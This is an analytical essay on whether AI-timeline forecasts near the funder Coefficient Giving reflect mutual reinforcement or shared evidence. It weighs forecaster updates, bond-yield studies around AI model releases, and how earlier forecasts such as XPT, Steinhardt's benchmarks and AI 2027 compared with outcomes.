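|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | Mostly earlier | Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, was an exception |
| During 2025 | Mostly later, among those who moved | Kokotajlo, Lifland, Metaculus, Dario Amodei and Peter Wildeford moved later; only Benjamin Todd moved earlier |
| January to April 2026 | Earlier | Everyone who updated moved earlier |

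FutureSearch attributes the changes to news about AI. In its account, ChatGPT and its successors made people expect AI sooner, a less impressive period followed, and rapid progress at Anthropic then moved the forecast dates earlier again.

A common cause explains why these forecasts moved later and then earlier better than a cascade does. A single reversal would fit either explanation, because modest public news can break a cascade. But when a cascade breaks, people go back to their own private evidence, which differs, so their forecasts should scatter. These forecasts mostly moved together. For cascades to explain that, one would have to break and another form in the opposite direction within about a year. People also herd less easily on dates than on yes-or-no decisions.

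The reversals also suggest that any feedback was weak. Suppose good news justifies moving a date two years earlier. After three rounds of the feedback equation, the shared estimate is 4.9 years earlier if *g* is 0.8 and 2.5 years earlier if *g* is 0.2. If the news then gets worse, so that only one year is justified, the estimate in the next round stays at 4.9 years with the higher *g* but falls to 1.5 with the lower one. The forecasters' quick reversals looked more like the case with the lower *g*, although nobody knows how long a round takes in real life.

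The 15 forecasters in the chart are not independent of each other, however. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, Cotra is at METR, whose data they both use, and most of the others read the same forums. News might have changed Kokotajlo's mind, and he might then have changed everyone else's. The chart would look the same as if each forecaster had reacted to the news separately, because FutureSearch rounded all the forecasts to four points in time, which hides who moved first. The chart also includes only people who have published at least two precise forecasts, and people are probably more likely to publish a new date when their forecast has changed dramatically.

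FutureSearch also noted that forecasters who can predict which way their next update will go should make that update now. Forecasters have mostly moved their dates earlier for years, which suggests that they were slow to absorb the evidence. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) supports this. It scored forecasts for the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected slower progress. A group whose members strongly reinforced each other's short timelines would be more likely to expect progress faster than what occurred.

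None of the people in the chart worked for Coefficient Giving in 2026, so it describes the surrounding community rather than the funder. Coefficient Giving committed twice as much to AI safety in 2025 as in 2024, even though many well-known forecasters were moving their dates later. This suggests that the funder does not react to every change in the community's views, although it may have planned the increase well beforehand.

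### When the researchers caught up

Older forecasts allow a direct comparison between the funder's staff and outsiders, and a common cause explains them less well. Between 2020 and August 2022, Cotra's median moved ten years earlier. AI Impacts surveyed researchers that summer, and the date they gave for high-level machine intelligence was only one year earlier than in the 2016 survey. In 2019, another survey had questioned some of the 2016 respondents again. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that their date had moved *later*, from 2062 to 2076. The timelines scare of 2017 had apparently not influenced them, though the group was small and the change was not statistically significant.

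It is more likely that Cotra saw where the technology was going before most researchers did than that she was only echoing the safety community. She shortened her timeline while the researchers' stayed the same, which is what we would expect if people around the funder were convincing one another. But after ChatGPT came out, the researchers shortened their timelines by 13 years in little more than a year. If Cotra had only been echoing the safety community, it would be a coincidence that so many outsiders soon changed their forecasts in the same direction. Open Philanthropy's staff were also paid to think about where the technology was going, while in 2023 only one researcher in ten had thought a great deal even about what such machines would do to society.

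Grace and colleagues mention that ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about AI safety, one from the Future of Life Institute, came out between the two surveys. The researchers' new dates may therefore reflect some of the safety community's warnings as well as AI progress. Their answers about specific tasks are a reason to take this possibility seriously. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in both years, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song. On average, researchers expected them only one year sooner in 2023 than in 2022, and they expected 11 of the 32 later.

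Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates could not move forward by as many years. But the date for human-level AI also moved much further in proportion, from 37 years away to 24. Researchers might reasonably have seen ChatGPT as a sign that one system could learn almost anything, which would bring that date forward more than the date for a single task such as folding laundry. Or they might have been influenced by a change in public opinion, as human-level AI came to seem less strange. AI Impacts did not ask respondents why their dates had changed, and most 2023 respondents had not taken part the year before.

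## What bond markets say about AI timelines

Bond traders are a useful check on AI timelines because they profit from being right and don't depend on AI safety grants. If transformative AI would push up long-term interest rates, anyone who expects it sooner than other traders do can borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and buy them back at a lower price after rates rise. A one-percentage-point rise in yield cuts the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years by about a quarter.

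*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), a winner of Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, gives two possible explanations for low long-term interest rates. Either AI was further off than many safety researchers thought, or traders were making a mistake worth at least $1 trillion in US government bonds alone.

However, as with bets on AGI itself, the winnings may be useless by the time they arrive. A trader who bets ten years too early may also run out of money before anyone else agrees, so some people who expect AI soon may sensibly choose not to bet.

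### Why very good and very bad AI should both raise rates

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. Someone deciding whether to lend $100 for 30 years has three reasons to spend it now instead. They may be impatient. They may doubt that anyone will be alive to collect. Or they may expect to be so much richer by then that another $100 would hardly matter. The stronger these reasons are, the more borrowers have to pay, which gives a simple formula:

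r = ρ + δ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the expected growth rate of people's consumption. The constant σ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. Chow and colleagues combine ρ and δ into one term and call the resulting equation the Ramsey rule.

Suppose impatience is 1% a year, σ is 1 and nobody fears extinction. If people expect 2% growth, the real interest rate is 1 + 2 = 3%, and if they expect 10% growth, it is 11%. With σ at 2, the same change would take the rate from 5% to 21%. Expecting AI to kill everyone would also raise the rate, because people would have less reason to save. A high rate would therefore show that traders expected something extreme, but not whether they expected it to be good or bad.

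Uncertainty makes the effect much smaller. Suppose traders see a 50% chance that transformative AI will raise growth to 10% in five years, and otherwise expect 2% growth for the next 30 years. A promise of $1 in 30 years is worth 41 cents today if growth stays at 2%, but only 5.5 cents if it jumps. The average is 23 cents, which corresponds to an interest rate of 4.9%. This is well below the midpoint of the rates implied by the two outcomes, because people value the dollar more if growth stays low and they are poorer.

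| What traders expect | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth | 3% |
| 10% growth, starting now | 11% |
| 10% growth, starting in five years | 9.7% |
| An even chance of 10% growth starting in five years or 2% growth throughout | 4.9% |
| 2% growth, with a 2% risk of extinction each year | 5% |

The scenario with an even chance of transformative AI resembles Karnofsky's current timeline, which has a median of about 2031. If traders agreed with him and expected transformative AI to bring 10% growth, the 30-year real rate should be about two percentage points higher than it would be without AI.

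### The evidence for the formula

The US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, up from below zero that March. To test whether real rates predict growth, Chow and colleagues looked at inflation-linked bonds from the US, Britain, Australia and Canada. Countries and years with higher real rates tended to have faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Based on that pattern, the US 10-year rate of 1.6% implied average growth of 2.6%, far below what would be expected in an AI boom. But growth in the four economies is correlated and the periods overlap, so the data contain much less independent evidence than the number of data points suggests.

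*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic version of the original essay, added inflation forecasts from 89 countries to estimate real rates from ordinary bonds. It also compared changes in real rates with changes in professional growth forecasts and with bursts of valuable patents, and both comparisons linked higher expected growth to higher real rates. But none of this data includes anything like transformative AI. Real rates in the original essay's data never went above 5%, so applying the formula to 10% growth means extrapolating a long way.

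The evidence on extinction is more indirect. No market has ever priced a confirmed threat to everyone, so Chow and colleagues relied on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but they don't show how a whole market would behave, especially if most traders never take the threat seriously.

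The newest version of the paper dates from June 2026. According to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), it again finds that real rates and growth rise together across countries, but its appendix lists several kinds of economic model in which faster growth leaves rates flat or lowers them. The 2023 essay claimed that "every mainstream economic model" pointed to higher rates.

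One exception concerns new products. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI only made existing goods cheaper, a rich person in 2050 would have little use for another dollar. But if it also led to treatments that added decades of healthy life, that person might still want the dollar badly, which would give people today a reason to save.

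### What yields imply now

Real yields have risen a good deal since the essay appeared. The US 10-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Kotok's *The Scott Bessent Trade* (2026) puts the 30-year yield at about 2.95% on 24 September.

A yield of 2.95% is almost exactly what the formula gives for 2% growth and no AI. But the same formula implies that traders in 2022, when the yield was 1.6%, expected growth of only 0.6%, so the values chosen for impatience and σ were probably wrong for that year. If 1.6% was instead the rate without AI, and AI caused the whole increase of 1.35 points, traders now see about a 39% chance that growth will jump to 10% in five years. The same yield can therefore imply a chance of zero or 39%, depending on what the rate would have been without AI, which nobody observes.

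AI probably did not cause the whole increase. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because investors expect faster growth. They consider inflation and government deficits more important. If a fifth of the increase since 2022 came from AI, the 39% would drop to about 9%. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) found that most of the rise in 10-year yields since February was in real yields, so higher expected inflation can't be the main cause of it.

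AI can also raise interest rates without anyone expecting it to transform the economy. A company that borrows to build a data centre competes with other borrowers for savings, whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2080. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments to the highest real borrowing costs in more than a decade. *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026) puts more of the blame on the US budget deficit, based on data about who in the economy saves and who borrows. The US Treasury has also been buying back long-term debt, which Brooks regards as an attempt to hold yields down.

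Bond yields have reacted inconsistently to bad news for AI companies, so these reactions don't settle the argument. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, reports that the 10-year yield fell 0.09 percentage points in a day amid an AI scare in mid-October 2026, despite two high inflation reports that would normally have raised it. Three weeks later, investors sold AI shares over fears of stricter rules for data centres, but Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, found essentially no effect on yields.

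### How bonds respond to new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi tried to separate AI's effect on bond yields from other influences by looking at many pieces of AI news together. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. For each date, they followed US government bond yields from 30 trading days before the release to 30 days after it.

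Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The simple formula predicts that they would have risen if traders thought the releases brought a boom or a catastrophe closer. Most of the fall came in the 10 to 15 trading days before a release and soon after it. Some movement before a release makes sense, because outside testers often get models before the public does.

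Yields move for many reasons, and a change of 0.1 points is small. The 10-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% in ten days of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). To check whether chance could explain their results, Andrews and Farboodi repeated their analysis 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates from the same years. In a window of 15 trading days either side of the release, random dates produced changes as extreme as the actual dates did about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. In the 30-day window they did so 13% of the time, which is weak evidence.

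They then sorted the releases by how the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved. It moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17. Random dates matched that fall less than 1% of the time in the shorter window and 4% of the time in the longer one. Yields did not move unusually in either direction around the other 13.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which disturbed bond markets for reasons unrelated to AI. Leaving out any single release date, however, made little difference to the estimates. The result is still fragile, because it became statistically insignificant when certain sets of two or three dates were left out, although yields still fell.

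Andrews and Farboodi used a version of the formula to translate the average fall into beliefs. The fall could mean that each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or that it lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that savings no longer matter.

Both translations are hard to believe once we add up the 30 releases. Expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, most of the roughly 2% that is normal in rich economies. The yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points, so it must have been at least that high before ChatGPT. That compounds to a 59% chance of extinction or limitless abundance within 30 years, at a time when few investors had given either much thought. Andrews and Farboodi agree that the estimates may seem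 surprisingly large, and say that the model's assumptions are implausible.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same pattern. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) introduced an earlier version of the study, covering releases in 2023 and 2024, with the single word "No". The 2026 version finds that AI releases move the prices of bonds with no direct connection to AI, and concludes that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

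### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Yields could fall on good news if most of the gains go to people who already own shares. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs would save more and might prefer safe government bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes economist Caleb Maresca's model of such an economy, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

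Chow and colleagues anticipated the objection about inequality. They replied that rich people's preferences affect asset prices more, and that an economy could not grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. The first reply fails if the rich mostly hold shares and leave safe bonds to others. The second is more persuasive for 30% growth than for 10%.

The predicted effect on interest rates depends heavily on the assumptions. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumed that households with more wealth when transformative AI arrives would control more of the AI's labour, and predicted much higher interest rates, up to 16%. Blockworks quotes Maresca as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

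Rich households could also lower yields by saving more. They tend to save a larger fraction of their income than other households, so if AI raises the value of their stocks, they have more money to put into safe assets. Andrews and Farboodi discuss a model of this kind by Ricardo Caballero, in which most people can become better off, whereas in Maresca's 2026 model the people who buy safe bonds may expect to become poorer.

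Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer an explanation based on the US government's finances. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than spending, which makes the government's debt easier to repay. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower yields by about 0.7 points, if traders took full account of it. On those figures, yields would fall by 0.1 points per release if each release added only about 0.014 points of growth. Thirty releases would add 0.43 points, which is easier to believe than a loss of 1.47.

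But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern of falls in the cost of insuring against a US default, which should have fallen if AI releases made US debt safer. Yields on corporate bonds also fell around the releases that looked like good news. Companies becoming safer might explain that, but so would a general increase in saving. Kung and Paron also acknowledge that Congress might use any windfall for tax cuts.

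None of these explanations accounts for why yields fell on good news but did not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. Another Metaculus question asked whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040. The forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 points around the 17 "good" releases and 0.5 points around the 13 "bad" ones. But almost all of that movement came from 2022 and 2023, because forecasters were already more than 95% sure of the answer by late 2023.

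The overall effect nearly disappears with a different choice of models. Most of the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied were closed models, which the company keeps on its own computers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examined 47 releases, including 23 open models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points around open ones, so the change across all the releases together was close to zero.

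Metaculus forecasts of AGI moved similarly around open and closed releases, so traders can't have been responding only to how near AGI seemed. They may also have cared about who would profit. Open models let many more companies build their own AI systems, and those companies may need to borrow to do so, which would raise rates. Or the two kinds of release may have coincided with different economic news. Björkegren's finding for open models is less secure than the one for closed models because it weakened in several of the checks. Andrews and Farboodi report similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek, two major developers of open models, but Björkegren included more developers and more open releases.

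### Why share prices answer a different question

Share prices of AI companies are a less clear guide to traders' timelines than bond prices. They mainly reflect expected profits, which could be enormous even if AI doesn't transform the economy. Chipmakers could also do well for years before an AI catastrophe, and fear of one would lower their share prices, while hope of a boom would raise them.

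Even a boom has an unclear effect on the stock market as a whole, because it can raise both profits and interest rates, and higher rates make future profits worth less today. If dividends grow as fast as the economy, a share is worth its yearly dividend divided by r − g, the interest rate minus the growth rate. With impatience at 1% and σ at 1, a share is worth 100 times its dividend whether growth is 2% or 10%, because the interest rate rises as much as growth does. With σ at 2, the same increase in growth would cut its value from 33 times the dividend to 9. Around the 30 releases, Andrews and Farboodi found few unusual movements in either the S&P 500 index or the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for several leading AI companies.

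### How independent the check is

Bond traders are more independent of Coefficient Giving than the forecasters on Metaculus or the expert panels. But the best evidence on how traders respond to AI uses forecasts from Metaculus, which has ties to Open Philanthropy and the AI safety community, to identify which releases were good news. Those ties could not have created the fall in yields, which also appears, though less strongly, when the releases aren't sorted at all. They could have affected which releases seemed responsible for the fall. Andrews and Farboodi measured the forecasts over the 15 trading days before and after each release, so the forecasters had time to react to the same commentary as the traders, or to the markets themselves.

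Björkegren sorted the releases without Metaculus, using ratings from a site where users compare answers from unnamed models. Neither a model's rating nor its distance from the best model of the time made a meaningful difference to yields. In that larger set of releases, the direction in which the Metaculus date moved made no meaningful difference either. The connection between bond yields and faster progress towards AGI therefore depends on which releases a study includes.

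The low yields of 2022 are the most awkward evidence on whether funders and grantees have talked each other into short timelines. Cotra's median had just moved to 2040, while investors with a great deal of money at stake were lending for 30 years at 1.6%. Either they had not noticed what Cotra had, or they did not believe it. The gap between Cotra and the investors, like the one between Cotra and the AI researchers surveyed that year, is consistent with either a feedback loop between funders and grantees or a funder that understood AI earlier than others did.

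Yields have since risen while Coefficient Giving's leaders have moved their dates earlier, as we would expect if both had a common cause. But deficits could explain most of the rise, and economists disagree about whether good news about AI should raise yields. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates. Until economists agree on the direction of the effect, neither funders nor their critics can use bond yields to test a median forecast of 2031.

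## Past forecasts compared with what happened

Nobody can yet score a forecast that transformative AI will arrive in 2031 or 2050. But many forecasts of intermediate steps, such as test scores and training budgets, have come due, and their outcomes don't depend on how often funders and grantees cite each other. On most of the questions resolved so far, AI advanced faster than funders, grantees or outsiders expected. If funders and grantees had talked each other into expecting too much too soon, it should have advanced more slowly than they predicted.

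### The 2022 tournament

The XPT had 169 participants, some superforecasters and the rest experts on threats to humanity. It ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Participants forecast alone and in teams over four stages. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the rules rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

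By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had put on four AI results that then happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions from school to professional level) | 7.2% | 25% |
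| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. But largely the same advance in language models led to all four. If we count them as a single result, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

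The participants sometimes overestimated technological progress. They expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually captured. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups were less accurate than a formula that just extended the current trend.

People close to AI safety also underestimated the olympiad result. A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled that Paul Christiano had put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 8%, almost the same as the tournament experts' forecast, and that Yudkowsky had put it at 16%.

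### The cost of the largest training runs

Bio Anchors assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Two years after it was published, forecasters in the XPT answered a similar question. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that the median superforecaster expected a cost of $35 million in 2024, about $100 million in 2030 and about $300 million in 2050.

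Aigazine's *OpenAI spent $7B on compute in 2024* estimates that GPT-4.5's final training run cost $400 million. If that is right, Cotra's figure was 2.5 times too high, the superforecasters' figure was 11 times too low, and OpenAI passed the superforecasters' figure for 2050 about 25 years early. Cotra's forecast was for 2025 and the superforecasters' was for 2024, so hers allowed an extra year for costs to rise. In 2022 she had also become less confident of a $1 billion run by 2025. But the superforecasters had two more years of evidence than Cotra, and their forecast for 2024 was already wrong by 2023.

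Many of the forecasters had estimated the current cost and then added a modest increase. Some thought that costs had been stable at around $10 million and that faster growth could not last. One team cited a post by AI Impacts, an Open Philanthropy grantee, in support of that view. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts of spending growth with Epoch AI's, which extended the historical trend, and the two ranges did not overlap.

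The experts began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, which made them less accurate. This looks like the kind of mutual influence that critics suspect among AI safety funders and grantees, but here it led the experts to expect slower progress.

Hadshar also put the superforecasters' estimates of computing prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model and left its other assumptions unchanged. The median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The largest cause was spending, which the superforecasters expected to double only every 8.4 years. However, they expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did. A funder that had replaced its own assumptions with theirs would have had a worse forecast of spending and a date about 40 years later.

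Total spending on computing has since grown far beyond either forecast for a single training run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals include experiments and serving customers, so they don't show how much Anthropic's largest training run cost.

### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

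In 2021, before the tournament, Steinhardt commissioned the forecasts that Open Philanthropy paid for. Forecasters on the Hypermind platform competed for $5,000 in prizes on each question. The best AI system at the time could solve about 7% of the problems in the MATH benchmark, and the forecasters expected that to rise to 52% by 2025. Steinhardt found this forecast so bold that he was not sure his own range would have included it.

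A Google model scored 50.3% on MATH in 2022. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* compared the first year's forecasts with the results. In the discussion below it, one of the forecasters said that Hypermind's software had limited how much uncertainty people could express. The forecaster thought this might explain the miss on MMLU, but that 50.3% on MATH would very likely have been above their 95th percentile even without the limit.

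In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt wrote that he and the experts he had talked to had also expected slower progress. He had asked some forecasters who specialised in AI for predictions as a check, and the results surprised them too. He later said that the better forecasters had adjusted quickly after the first surprise and had mostly been well calibrated since.

Open Philanthropy's funding evidently did not lead forecasters to predict early AI advances. Steinhardt guesses that it mainly led him to use Hypermind instead of Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters.

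### What the errors imply about a loop

These results are evidence against the simplest version of the loop, in which people around the funder expected rapid progress only because they kept hearing one another predict it. Forecasts formed that way would have had no particular connection to what AI companies were about to do, but what happened was closer to their forecasts than to the superforecasters'. A better explanation is that people in AI safety responded to the same evidence of rapid progress, which was available by about 2020, sooner than most others did.

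The direction of the insiders' errors also counts against a strong loop, as it did in Todd's scoring of more recent forecasts. Cotra's forecast of training costs was probably too high, but she was too cautious about algorithms, and Christiano gave the olympiad result only an 8% chance.

People in a cascade are often right, so accurate forecasts don't prove that the people around the funder reached their views independently. Accuracy does make it less likely that they all followed a mistaken leader.

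The comparison with outsiders is also imperfect, because the tournament's experts came from fields concerned with existential risk. Some of them probably shared the safety community's views, so their higher AI forecasts may partly reflect those views. Selection could help explain the result too. If people who understood AI early were more likely to go into AI safety, a funder could have gathered good forecasters without improving anyone's judgment.

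A participant in the dispute over Open Philanthropy's beliefs said that several of the organization's advisers made unusually large returns by betting that AI would progress faster than markets expected. Conformity alone would not have made those bets profitable, although a few investors may have been lucky.

### From test scores to real work

In January 2026, Cotra forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that AI completes about half the time. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours. Cotra expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40, but soon judged this forecast much too low. By early March, the newest model had reached about 12 hours, though the uncertainty ran from 5 to 66. Cotra had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics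 journal that year, but concluded in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* that this prediction had probably failed too.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates that they had doubled about every seven months historically and every four and a half months in the first part of 2025. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks whose answers researchers can check. That is close to Cotra's original median, although METR has added harder tasks since January.

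Two outside analyses suggest that the trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the lengths of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. This never changed the doubling time by more than 10%, but a plausible error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

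AI does worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI has tried to measure the gap between how AI models perform on tests and in jobs, using tasks from its own work such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round in October with six models and 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models averaged 65% of the marks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models. Anthropic's Claude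 Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models did any task to the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In research, they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

The best average therefore rose by 17 points in about a month, while the number of tasks done to an employee's standard stayed at zero. People who expect AI to transform the economy soon can cite the rise, and sceptics can cite the lack of tasks done to that standard, even if both groups correctly predicted the mathematics olympiad result.

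The tournament's superforecasters made the same distinction. They gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, but gave only a 3.75% chance to transformative AI, which the question defined as world output growing more than 15% in a year. Their failure to predict benchmark results is a good reason to trust the first number less, but it is little evidence about whether AGI would lead to such growth. The experts' answers were inconsistent. They gave growth above 15% a 16% chance by 2070 but a 10% chance by 2100, even though the later period includes the earlier one.

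Revenue is a more direct measure of economic change than test scores, and it has also exceeded at least one insider's forecast. Cotra expected the annual revenue of leading AI companies to reach about $17 billion by the end of 2025. It reached about $30.5 billion, which was still only about 0.1% of US GDP.

The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Better evidence will come in 2030, when forecasts about employment and the software industry's share of the US economy can be checked. Participants also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

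### Scoring *AI 2027*

The same test applies to forecasts of very rapid progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario (2025) describes AI automating AI research and quickly becoming far more capable than people. A member of the team has said that it was never a confident prediction of AGI in 2027, though they considered 2027 roughly the most likely single year. Someone can hold that view and still think AGI will probably arrive later, because the later years combined can be more likely than not. Kokotajlo now thinks "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been a better title.

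In its first months the scenario ran ahead of events. Participants in *tdko's Shortform*, a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, compared it with the results for GPT-5 that August:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, rising from about 64% to 85% by the end of the month. The actual score was 75%, about half the predicted gain.
- Its fastest curve showed AI completing four-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2025. GPT-5 managed 25 minutes.

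Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had also thought that AI might complete eight-hour tasks half the time by then, but GPT-5 reached that success rate only on tasks of up to 2 hours and 17 minutes. He concluded that progress was faster than in earlier years but slower than the arguments for a sudden jump had suggested. People who expect AI soon can therefore be too early even when most forecasters are too late, as we would expect if funders and grantees reinforced each other's short timelines.

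Naam (2026) makes a harsher comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, based on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. In the original *AI 2027* scenario, the tasks that models complete with 80% reliability are 111 times as long as those OpenAI reports and 114 times as long as those Google reports. Naam's figures imply that the companies' models complete internal tasks of only about 9 to 12 minutes at that reliability.

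Most of that gap comes from the difference between benchmarks and ordinary work. Naam also estimated what the same models would score on METR's tasks, and those estimates are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. The scenario was therefore about three times too high on the kind of task it was forecasting (111 ÷ 33 and 114 ÷ 41), or about half a year early if horizons double every 3.6 months. The larger gap, of more than 100 times, matters more for anyone who uses the scenario to predict when AI will replace researchers.

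Naam considers the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would make their AI look worse than it is. Naam also considers the objection that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be well ahead of OpenAI and Google.

The AI Futures Project's latest revision, from November 2026, still projects a rapid takeoff fairly soon. It draws mostly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research. This supports the mechanism in *AI 2027*, but not its exact dates.

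Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust. A funder that counted METR's assessment and the AI Futures Project's revision as two separate reasons to expect AI soon would be counting much of the same evidence twice.
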